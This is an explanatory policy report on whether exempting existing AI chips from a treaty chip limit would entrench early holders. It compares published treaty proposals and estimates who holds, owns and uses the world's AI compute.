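# Whether exempting existing AI chips from a treaty limit entrenches early holders

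## Chip limits, existing stocks and the dispute in outline

A chip limit is a treaty ceiling on the AI chips that a state or company may hold. AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run AI models in data centres. A few American companies already own most of them, so anyone drafting a chip limit has to decide what happens to existing chips. Exempting them would leave their owners with a large head start over everyone who comes later, but taking them away would give the owners and their governments good reason to reject the treaty.

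No such chip limit exists as of December 2026, and the politics of that year were unfavorable to one. In September, US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI development, saying America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. The closest thing to a national quota was a US export rule that capped many countries at about 50,000 chips each, but the US government has since dropped it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

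### AI chips and why treaty designers count them

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a large body of data. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished numbers to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and AI chips specialise in doing much of it in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. One such chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about 1,000 watts. A frontier project, which aims to produce the most capable models of its day, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them.

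The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a laboratory uses its computing capacity, or "compute", to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, and that capacity used for one is not available for the others. A chip limit therefore restricts a company's income as well as its research, which helps to explain why owners would fight over an exemption.

Treaty designers turn to chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone with access to a trained model or a description of a method can copy it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that hardware is different because large clusters of chips are detectable, a government can deny people access to chips, their capacity is measurable, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies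 (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory inside them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the kinds of hardware useful for AI could change.

Existing chips are harder to count than new ones, but many can be traced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against building superintelligence. The difficulty of finding small sites matters more for enforcement than for the dispute over exemptions,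 which is mainly about large stocks.

A count also needs a unit, because chips differ so much. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines it as the number of 8-bit operations per second that the maker specifies for the chip, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. In Epoch AI's production data, an AMD MI300X comes out at about 1.3 H100-equivalents, a Google TPU v5e at 0.2, and the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at 0.15. A treaty that counted chips without this conversion would treat all three alike. The conversion relies on paper specifications, so it misses differences in memory and networking that affect real performance.

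### Exemption, baseline and replacement

Grandfathering means wholly or partly exempting chips held before a cut-off date from a chip limit. The word comes from late nineteenth-century laws in the American South that excused men from new voting tests if their ancestors had been able to vote. The tests therefore shut out Black citizens but spared poor whites. Regulators now use grandfathering for fisheries, water, power plants and carbon emissions. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of these environmental uses, defines the practice as "preferential treatment to existing resource users over new entrants based on prior use".

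The size of the exemption depends on the baseline, the stock that each party declares at the cut-off date. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter any control regime through such declarations. Under a plain ceiling, a party gains by hiding chips. Grandfathering changes that incentive because each declared chip enlarges the exemption. A party may then be tempted to overstate its stock, but inspectors can catch this by asking to see the chips, which is easier than finding hidden ones.

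The cut-off date matters more for AI chips than for almost anything else governments have grandfathered, because the stock grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips added in the past year make up about 70% of total capacity, so moving the cut-off date back by one year shrinks the exempt capacity by about 70%. Announcing the date in advance would also set off a rush to buy chips. For this reason, Nash recommends in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that governments base grandfathered rights on a period before they announce the plan. *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, an economic analysis of the same problem, identifies the expectation of a traditional grandfathering rule as the most damaging case.

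Chips also wear out and become outdated. Their life cycle is typically only a few years, according to the commentary on the draft treaty's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*. An exemption for particular chips would therefore shrink as those chips are retired, unless the treaty adds a right to replace them with new ones. A replacement right would turn the exemption into a permanent quota. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, a chip bought four years later would do roughly 6.5 times the work, and replacing old chips one for one would multiply an owner's capacity by the same factor. Defining the replacement right in H100-equivalents, rather than in number of chips, avoids this.

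### The two arguments

The case against exemption is that it would turn the incumbents' early lead into a legal right. Without a treaty, a latecomer can catch up by buying chips if it has the money and the seller's government allows the sale. A limit closes that route. If the treaty exempts existing chips, the whole burden of the limit falls on those who had not yet built, including states that were too poor to build and states that export controls had kept from buying. The exemption also fails to reward restraint, because a company that held back from buying before the cut-off date gets a smaller exemption than one that bought all it could. *Grandfathering* finds the same flaw in environmental policy, where users who expect an exemption lose their reason to cut back early.

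The case for exemption is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a chip limit without the largest holders would limit very little. At the mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a million H100s cost roughly $31 billion. Owners would probably refuse to surrender such a valuable stock while rivals might be hiding theirs. The same review that criticises grandfathering concludes that it "can be the only possible mechanism for bringing stakeholders to the table". Even a very strict proposal makes this concession. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring, but it would allow existing chips to remain as a compromise between political viability and efficacy. It also concedes that the political will for such an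 agreement does not yet exist.

Both arguments can be right, since one concerns the effect of a treaty in force and the other concerns whether there will be a treaty at all. Each also proves less than its supporters tend to want. Even if incumbents will not accept confiscation, they might accept something less than a full exemption with a permanent replacement right. The complaint that exemption preserves a lead holds only if the lead would otherwise have shrunk.

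### Entrenchment as a comparison

Here, "entrenchment" means a lead that lasts longer under the agreement than it would have lasted without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so any claim about entrenchment depends partly on a forecast of the market and of export policy.

A large lead in chips today does not guarantee a lasting advantage, because chip stocks go out of date quickly. World capacity roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and about 20 million H100-equivalents had been produced by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of that earlier total. An incumbent therefore has to keep buying chips to hold its lead. Scher and colleagues discuss the related objection that new chips will soon outnumber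 the old ones by so much that the old ones hardly matter. While growth continues, the old chips' share does shrink, and after two years of 3.3-fold annual growth today's chips would make up about 9% of the total. But a strict chip limit would stop that growth and leave the old chips as nearly the whole stock, so an exemption is worth more when the limit is tighter.

Three tests make the comparison concrete.

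The share test asks what part of the total stock the incumbents hold, with and without the agreement. Suppose a party holds a share *s* of the stock at the cut-off date. Without a treaty, the stock grows by a factor *G* and the party buys a share *p* of everything added. Leaving worn-out chips aside, its later share is

(*s* + (*G* − 1) × *p*) / *G*.

A complete freeze keeps the share at *s*. So the freeze entrenches the party on this test only if *p* is smaller than *s*, meaning the party would have bought a smaller part of the new chips than it holds of the old ones. Recently the opposite has been true of the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), whose combined share of world compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a treaty had frozen all holdings in early 2024, with a full exemption for existing chips, the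 five would have ended 2025 with 63% instead of 71%.

The result also depends on who counts as the holder of a chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A treaty that assigns chips to their owners would give the exemption for those rented chips to the cloud companies.

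The training test is whether a newcomer can gather enough compute to train a frontier model. It concerns an absolute amount of compute, so its result can differ from that of the share test. The freeze of early 2024 would have held the hyperscalers back, but it would also have left each newcomer with the compute it already had, in most cases close to nothing. However, a limit that binds the incumbents may stop the compute needed for a frontier model from rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later, so a newcomer that matched the earlier figure in 2025 had about a seventeenth of OpenAI's compute. Newcomers can rent compute instead of owning chips, if the treaty allows it and the owners are willing. Better methods also reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

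The duration test is how long the gap in capability lasts. Gan models a leading country that halts development while a follower, six months behind, continues. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, an input Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the outset, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from the spread of the leader's methods, but this contribution disappears as the gap closes. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader, the same six-month gap closes in 4.4 months. The model assumes that the leader stands still and that compute keeps growing on both sides, so these numbers do not carry over to a treaty that caps chips. More compute would probably still help a follower catch up faster under such a treaty, so a rule that holds latecomers to small stocks should be expected to prolong the gap.

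### A four-party example

An invented example helps to separate these effects. Four parties, A, B, C and D, hold 75, 15, 8 and 2 units of a world stock of 100. The split is uneven, as real holdings are, but the parties do not represent particular countries or firms. A unit is a fixed amount of computing capacity, so newer chips do not distort the count.

Suppose holder A has 75 of the 100 units in the existing chip stock, and without a treaty the stock would triple to 300. If A bought 60% of the 200 new units, it would have 195, and its share would fall from 75% to 65%. If it bought 80%, it would have 235, and its share would rise to 78%. A freeze that fully exempts existing chips would keep A's share at 75%, so it would entrench A in the first case and restrain it in the second.

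Suppose the treaty allows each party 10 units, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, and they all build up to the limit.

| Party | Stock at the cut-off date | Limit of 10, no exemption | Limit of 10, existing chips exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| World | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Without an exemption, A has to give up 65 of its 75 units, or about 87%, and it is hard to see why it would sign. With the exemption, existing chips don't count toward the limit, and each party may add 10 new ones. A's share then drops to about 61% and that of D, the latecomer, rises from 2% to nearly 9%, but A still holds 73 more units than D, as before. Whether D can train a frontier model with its 12 units depends on how many units that takes.

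The last column also covers only the first few years. If the treaty grants no right to replace the 100 exempt units, they wear out and all four parties gradually fall to 10 each, the level confiscation would have imposed immediately. If the treaty allows replacement, A can stay at 85 for as long as the treaty lasts.

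## What published proposals do with chips already owned

Three published proposals are detailed enough to show what would happen to existing chips. The first is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The second is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project. The third is the Secure Chips Agreement, from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). No government has negotiated any of them, so they show what their designers want rather than what states would sign. All three would let owners keep most of their existing chips, but they differ a good deal in what owners could still do with them.

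### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips in one place or on one network with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Article V gives each party 120 days to find and register every such cluster on its territory and move it into facilities open to inspectors. Smaller sets may stay where they are, unmonitored. An appendix sets a more lenient schedule. Monitoring would begin on the first day at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and reach sites above 100 by day 100, but it could take two years to reach clusters between 16 and 100.

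Under the published proposals, existing owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of small clusters may have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments may also buy chips, or offer owners incentives, such as subsidised electricity, to move them to monitored sites. In the United States, a compulsory purchase could rest on the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires compensation. Loss of chips without payment appears mainly as a penalty for violations. A state that withdraws from the treaty must also send its clusters abroad or disable them.

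The rules for new chips are fairly generous to latecomers that join. Sales within and between parties carry a presumption of approval, and the draft sets no ceiling on what a country may hold. Sales to non-parties carry a presumption of denial, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips through the cloud. Latecomers that join might never get to make their own chips, however, because sales of chipmaking equipment require consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues justify this stricter rule by pointing out that a factory could go on producing chips long after its owner had left the agreement.

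One clause of the draft could work much like a chip limit, because it would let the Council cap annual production at a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". Existing holders could take most of the output to replace old chips, leaving newcomers to compete for the modest expansion. The draft also restricts research into faster chips, so replacing chips one for one would add less capacity than it does today. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring production proves unworkable. Newcomers could then get chips only from existing holders.

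### Keeping the chips but losing the advantage

The MIRI draft relies mostly on restricting how parties use their chips, rather than on restricting ownership. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off.

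The ban threshold would sharply limit what a large owner could do with its chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in under three hours, 1,000 in about 12 days and 100 in nearly four months. An incumbent with a thousand times as many chips as a latecomer would finish a run sooner and could attempt more runs if inspectors approved them, but it could not do a larger run. It would have no advantage in training new frontier models, because neither may train one.

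The incumbent can still use its chips to serve customers with existing models, and more chips can serve more customers. The models are another advantage, perhaps a more durable one. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the proposed ceiling. Their owners could continue to run them and train them a little further, using up to 10²³ operations. A latecomer could not train anything on the same scale. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the ceiling.

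The draft effectively exempts existing models as well as chips, and models, unlike chips, do not wear out. Latecomers can download the many models that developers have released openly, but not those that companies keep private. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead in AI among the costs of their agreement. They seem right about future progress, which would largely stop, but less so about the private models that American companies already have.

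A third country would also have less control over its chips than the United States or China, even if it owned as many. Every active decision of the Executive Council needs consensus, so either power could block an order to give up its own hardware. A third country has no such veto, and it would need approval from both powers' inspectors for a medium-sized training run.

### Plan A

Plan A is meant to help latecomers reach the frontier. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and then training pauses. After long negotiations, it resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and provide access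 to their models. Latecomers would not have to rediscover the leaders' methods, but they would still need hardware.

Under Plan A, both existing and new chips would go to audited "whitesites". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would have a similar view of American chips. The sites would also be deliberately vulnerable. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. Either side could cripple the other's chips if it were willing to lose its own, an arrangement the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction.

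Plan A separates ownership from control further than the MIRI draft does. An American company would still own its chips, but a rival government could stop them from running. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and data centres in third countries as possible additions, but leave both out of their text. Plan A goes this far because a large stock of chips remains dangerous even while rules restrict its use. If the deal collapsed, whoever held the chips could make very fast progress with them.

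Plan A would also allow the world's stock of AI chips to grow far beyond its current size. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the plan's worldwide caps on inference as 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that retain no user data and 100 billion for services that offer no such guarantee. The higher cap is about 5,000 times the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had produced by the end of 2025. If the world ever built that much, today's stock would be about 0.02% of the total, and exempting it would make almost no difference to anyone's final share, which would depend on who was allowed to build the rest.

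Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan that relies at least partly on an auction. It would limit how fast new computing capacity and robots enter use, and governments would auction permits for scarce automation capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. An auction gives existing owners no formal preference, but it favours bidders with a lot of money. Hyperscalers have more than most, so a latecomer might need reserved permits or cheap finance to benefit.

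### Two objections to Plan A

The same critique argues that Plan A lacks a real procedure for making decisions between states. Plan A details how governments would observe each other's chips and could destroy them, but offers little on how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. More generally, the scenario's rule is that a training practice is banned when a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. The critic doubts that either China or the United States would expose its economy to the other on those terms.

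One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Even without one, the author argued, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation, with governments handling disputes case by case. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against having no agreement at all, but it does less to answer the critic's point that states may refuse to join without knowing the procedure. The lack of a set procedure is a particular problem for chip allocation, because dividing a scarce supply produces a new dispute every year, and votes weighted by bargaining power would tend to favour states that already have large stocks.

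Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to how the plan treats third countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and Friedman expects them to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. The plan treats Canada and Mongolia, which would host Chinese and American data centres respectively, more as convenient locations than as sovereign states. The author's reply to the other critique addresses this only indirectly, by noting that Plan A would spread frontier AI to more companies in more countries. That would benefit third countries but would not give them a part in writing the terms.

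Friedman also sees a problem for any rule on existing chips. A deal that let Chinese firms catch up would be attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington, while one that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring cannot remove that conflict, and the parties would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations. By Friedman's account, the scenario's contributors individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and their own analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years at roughly 48%.

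### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal would restrict chip imports but not the chips states already own. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not met the safeguards of a proposed International AI Agency. The proposal is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. States that complied could buy and accumulate large amounts of computing capacity, and a state that failed to comply could regain access by doing so later.

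The proposal fully exempts existing chips, though it does not use that term. Belfield considers this tolerable because an owner who cannot buy new chips soon can no longer compete. That argument applies to an incumbent that breaks the rules, but one that follows them keeps its old chips and goes on buying new ones. Nothing in the agreement would therefore narrow its lead over a latecomer with less money.

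Belfield would introduce the controls in stages. The first is a chip registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Custody records and random audits come next, followed by security features in new chips, possibly including a remote switch-off. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only at the last stage. Chips sold before the third stage would mostly lack the new security features. This would give early buyers a second, temporary exemption, because for a few years their hardware would be harder to control than anything a latecomer could buy.

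Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide between states allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, and expects that large importers without effective AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent it. Belfield responds that export controls already shut some countries out, and that the agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. The strength of that response depends on the export rules in force, and Belfield was writing in September 2024. Belfield also proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and leading companies that would eventually take over frontier training. A compliant latecomer outside that group might own many modern chips and still have no part in building the most capable models.

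### What the texts leave open about allocation

| Proposal | Chips already owned | What a latecomer may acquire |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Owners keep them under monitoring and may not use them for large training runs | Any number if it joins, unless the Council caps production; chipmaking equipment only with US and Chinese consent |
| Plan A | Owners keep them in audited sites, where a rival power can disable them | Published methods and access to models; new capacity subject to limits on growth |
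| Secure Chips Agreement | Owners keep them, with no new limit on the stock | Large quantities if its state complies with the safeguards |

Neither the MIRI draft nor the Secure Chips Agreement assigns any state a number of chips. Both let the market divide chips among eligible buyers, which works tolerably well for latecomers while supply is growing but would not under a production cap. The MIRI draft provides for such a cap without settling who gets the chips. Its term "replacement" could mean that each owner may replace its own chips, or only that world production may match the number that wear out.

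The wording of the production clause allows very different outcomes, depending on who gets the additional chips. In the example of the four invented parties, A holds 75 of 100 units and D holds 2. Suppose that everyone may replace worn-out chips and that the Council allows 5 additional units a year, so the world has 150 units after ten years. If the additional units go to parties in proportion to their existing stocks, A ends with 112.5 and D with 3, so their shares stay at 75% and 2%. If all of them go to D, it ends with 52 units, or about 35%, while A keeps its 75 units and its share falls to 50%.

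The draft's register records chip clusters by the territory they are in, which is useful for inspectors. If negotiators later used the register as the baseline for national quotas, an American company's data centre in the Gulf would count towards the host country's exemption, even if the company controlled every chip in it. The draft also sets no cut-off date for such a baseline, so buyers could rush to acquire chips before the Council imposes a production cap.

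## Who holds the world's AI chips

Any national quota based on a register of chips needs a rule for deciding whose chips they are. Every chip has a host country, an owner and a user, and the three often differ. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, had the computing capacity of 200,000 H100s by February 2025. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as its owner and Anthropic as its user. A treaty could plausibly credit those chips to either company.

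Both companies in that case are American. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a harder case. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those chips would be added to the host country's baseline if chips were counted by location, to Singapore's if counted by owner, and to China's if counted by user.

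The same mismatch appears in the rest of the industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam, by contrast, has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. They add that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough to establish government control. This matters for a chip limit because a state can only promise to restrict chips it can control through their owner or the building that houses them.

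### Where the chips are

By location, the United States has received 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022, and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These estimates date from October 2026 and rest on customs records and data on domestic production. The customs records have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

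*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count that used a different method, found nearly the same American share. Of the total performance of the 500 systems in its data, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. The Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters up to July 2025, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

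If the 72% and 10% are right, every other country shares the remaining 18%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives Europe 5% of global AI compute, which would leave about 13% for the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Canada, Africa, Latin America and everyone else. The two sources may define their shares differently, so this remainder is approximate. No single region in this group could have a baseline above that 13%, which is about half of what Google owns.

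Lists of large sites show a still wider gap between the United States and China. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, were in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Such lists are useful for judging who could do a very large training run in one place, but they are a poor basis for national baselines because most of the world's chips are in sites the lists do not cover.

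### Who owns them

Five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, the largest of them, had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's capacity, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

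No company publishes a full inventory, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculates the number of chips sold from chipmakers' reported revenue and estimated prices, then divides those chips among buyers. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easy to assign, but Nvidia's are harder because the company says only that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending to work out each buyer's share. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

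Dividing Nvidia's sales among its buyers takes a lot of judgement. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024, for example. Using the same share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, just as Meta was building AI data centres faster. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to 13%. Two percentage points of Nvidia's sales is a lot of chips, so a treaty would have to base exemptions on declarations and inspections, not on estimates like these.

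Inspections can be slow even when a chipmaker checks its own customer. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified substantially all of them, Grunewald reports.

The word "owner" also needs a legal definition. In its notes to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI says it assigns ownership informally. Outside investors or a data centre's developer may own some of the chips it credits to a technology company, as with some of xAI's sites. A company may also pledge a data centre to its lenders as security. If a treaty made the right to hold chips scarce, those investors and lenders could claim part of the exemption. The date of ownership is also uncertain, because chipmakers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and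 the chips may not run in a data centre until months later.

### How many chips China has

China's baseline could vary by a factor of almost two, depending on which chips are counted. The newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* gives Chinese companies about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad from its ownership figures. It separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding that range to the 1.16 million gives roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million, or 7% to 14% of the world's stock of about 20 million.

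The United States would probably not want to exempt chips that reached China in breach of US export rules. But if the treaty exempted only legally bought chips, Chinese owners would have a strong reason to keep the others off the register. Grandfathering would then lose one of its practical advantages, which is that it rewards owners for declaring what they have.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, a baseline that counted only chips Chinese companies had bought legally would miss that share. Renting from a foreign company like Megaspeed is generally legal, so the rented chips would probably be registered, but under another country's name.

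Another stock of chips has not yet entered mainland China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same rated 8-bit performance as the H100, so this stockpile equals about half of all Chinese companies' legal holdings at the end of 2025. Whether it belongs in China's baseline would depend on who legally owns the chips and how the treaty treats Hong Kong.

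### Who uses them

Counting chips by user changes the ranking of companies more than that of countries. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American developers in December 2025 with its description of where each developer gets its chips.

| Developer | Capacity used (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
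| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of the world's stock. OpenAI, probably the world's largest user of frontier AI compute, and Anthropic account for 2.9 million of that, nearly all rented. An exemption for owners would go to the cloud providers that rent out these chips, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI models. Under a tight chip limit, a provider with exempt chips could raise the rent or keep the capacity for itself.

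An exemption for users would have its own difficulties. Tenants can change from month to month, and one cloud company may serve thousands of them. Estimates of users' chips are also far less certain than those for owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that developers rarely disclose their chips, so it bases its estimates on electrical power and spending, using models that it says involve some guesswork. The estimated range for Google DeepMind is especially wide because a large share of Google's chips serve outside customers or other parts of the company, and Google does not say how many.

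Companies that rent chips may also become owners. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Broadcom, which until then had supplied them to Google, planned to sell to outside customers. Anthropic can afford the purchase, having spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A cut-off date at the end of 2025 would have given Anthropic almost no exemption as an owner, but a date one year later could give it a substantial one.

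### How concentrated the holdings are

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal holders score 100. Squaring gives the largest holders most of the weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score. US competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

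If chips are assigned to the country where they are located, the American share of 72% contributes 5,184 (72²) to the index, and China's 10% adds 100. The other countries add at most about 160, assuming none has a larger share than China. The index is therefore between roughly 5,280 and 5,450, equivalent to fewer than two equal holders. Assigning chips by the owner's nationality gives a similar result. The five hyperscalers alone bring the American share to at least 71%, which puts the index above 5,000 before counting SpaceX, CoreWeave and other American owners.

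For firms, the index is much lower and less certain. Google's quarter of the stock contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers together own about 46%. If their shares were equal and all other owners were tiny, the index would be about 1,150. It could reach about 1,600 if one of the four nearly matched Google and the owners outside the five were as large as possible without overtaking any hyperscaler. Dividing the 46% in proportion to the four companies' Nvidia purchases in 2025 gives about 1,250, equivalent to eight equal holders. This estimate is slightly low because it leaves out the smaller owners.

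Exemptions raise different concerns for firms than for states. Several large competing firms would receive exemptions, and competition between them could continue. Among states, the United States would receive most of the exempt capacity. If a treaty assigned exemptions to states, the US government could decide how to divide a very large allowance among American companies, while most other governments would have almost no allowance to distribute.

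Analysts can also use the index to compare treaty designs. In the hypothetical four-party example, holdings of 75, 15, 8 and 2 units give an index of 5,918. If each party adds 10 new units to its exempt stock, the index falls to about 4,240, although the largest holder keeps all of its existing stock. Equal holdings would give 2,500. The index describes holdings on a single date, so it can show who benefits when the treaty takes effect but not how long the benefit lasts.

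### What the cut-off date would change

The stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a little slower than its average since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 62% of the total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

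Parties' chip stocks have grown at different rates, so the cut-off date affects their relative positions as well as the total. The table compares a cut-off at the start of 2024 with one at the end of 2025. The first-column figures for the world and the hyperscalers are rough because they are extrapolated using 3.3-fold annual growth.

| Party | Start of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Loss from the earlier date |
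|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 1.8 million | about 20 million | 91% |
| Five hyperscalers, as owners | about 1.2 million | about 14 million | 92% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 244,000 | 1.16 million | 79% |
| OpenAI, as a user | 103,000 | 1.74 million | 94% |

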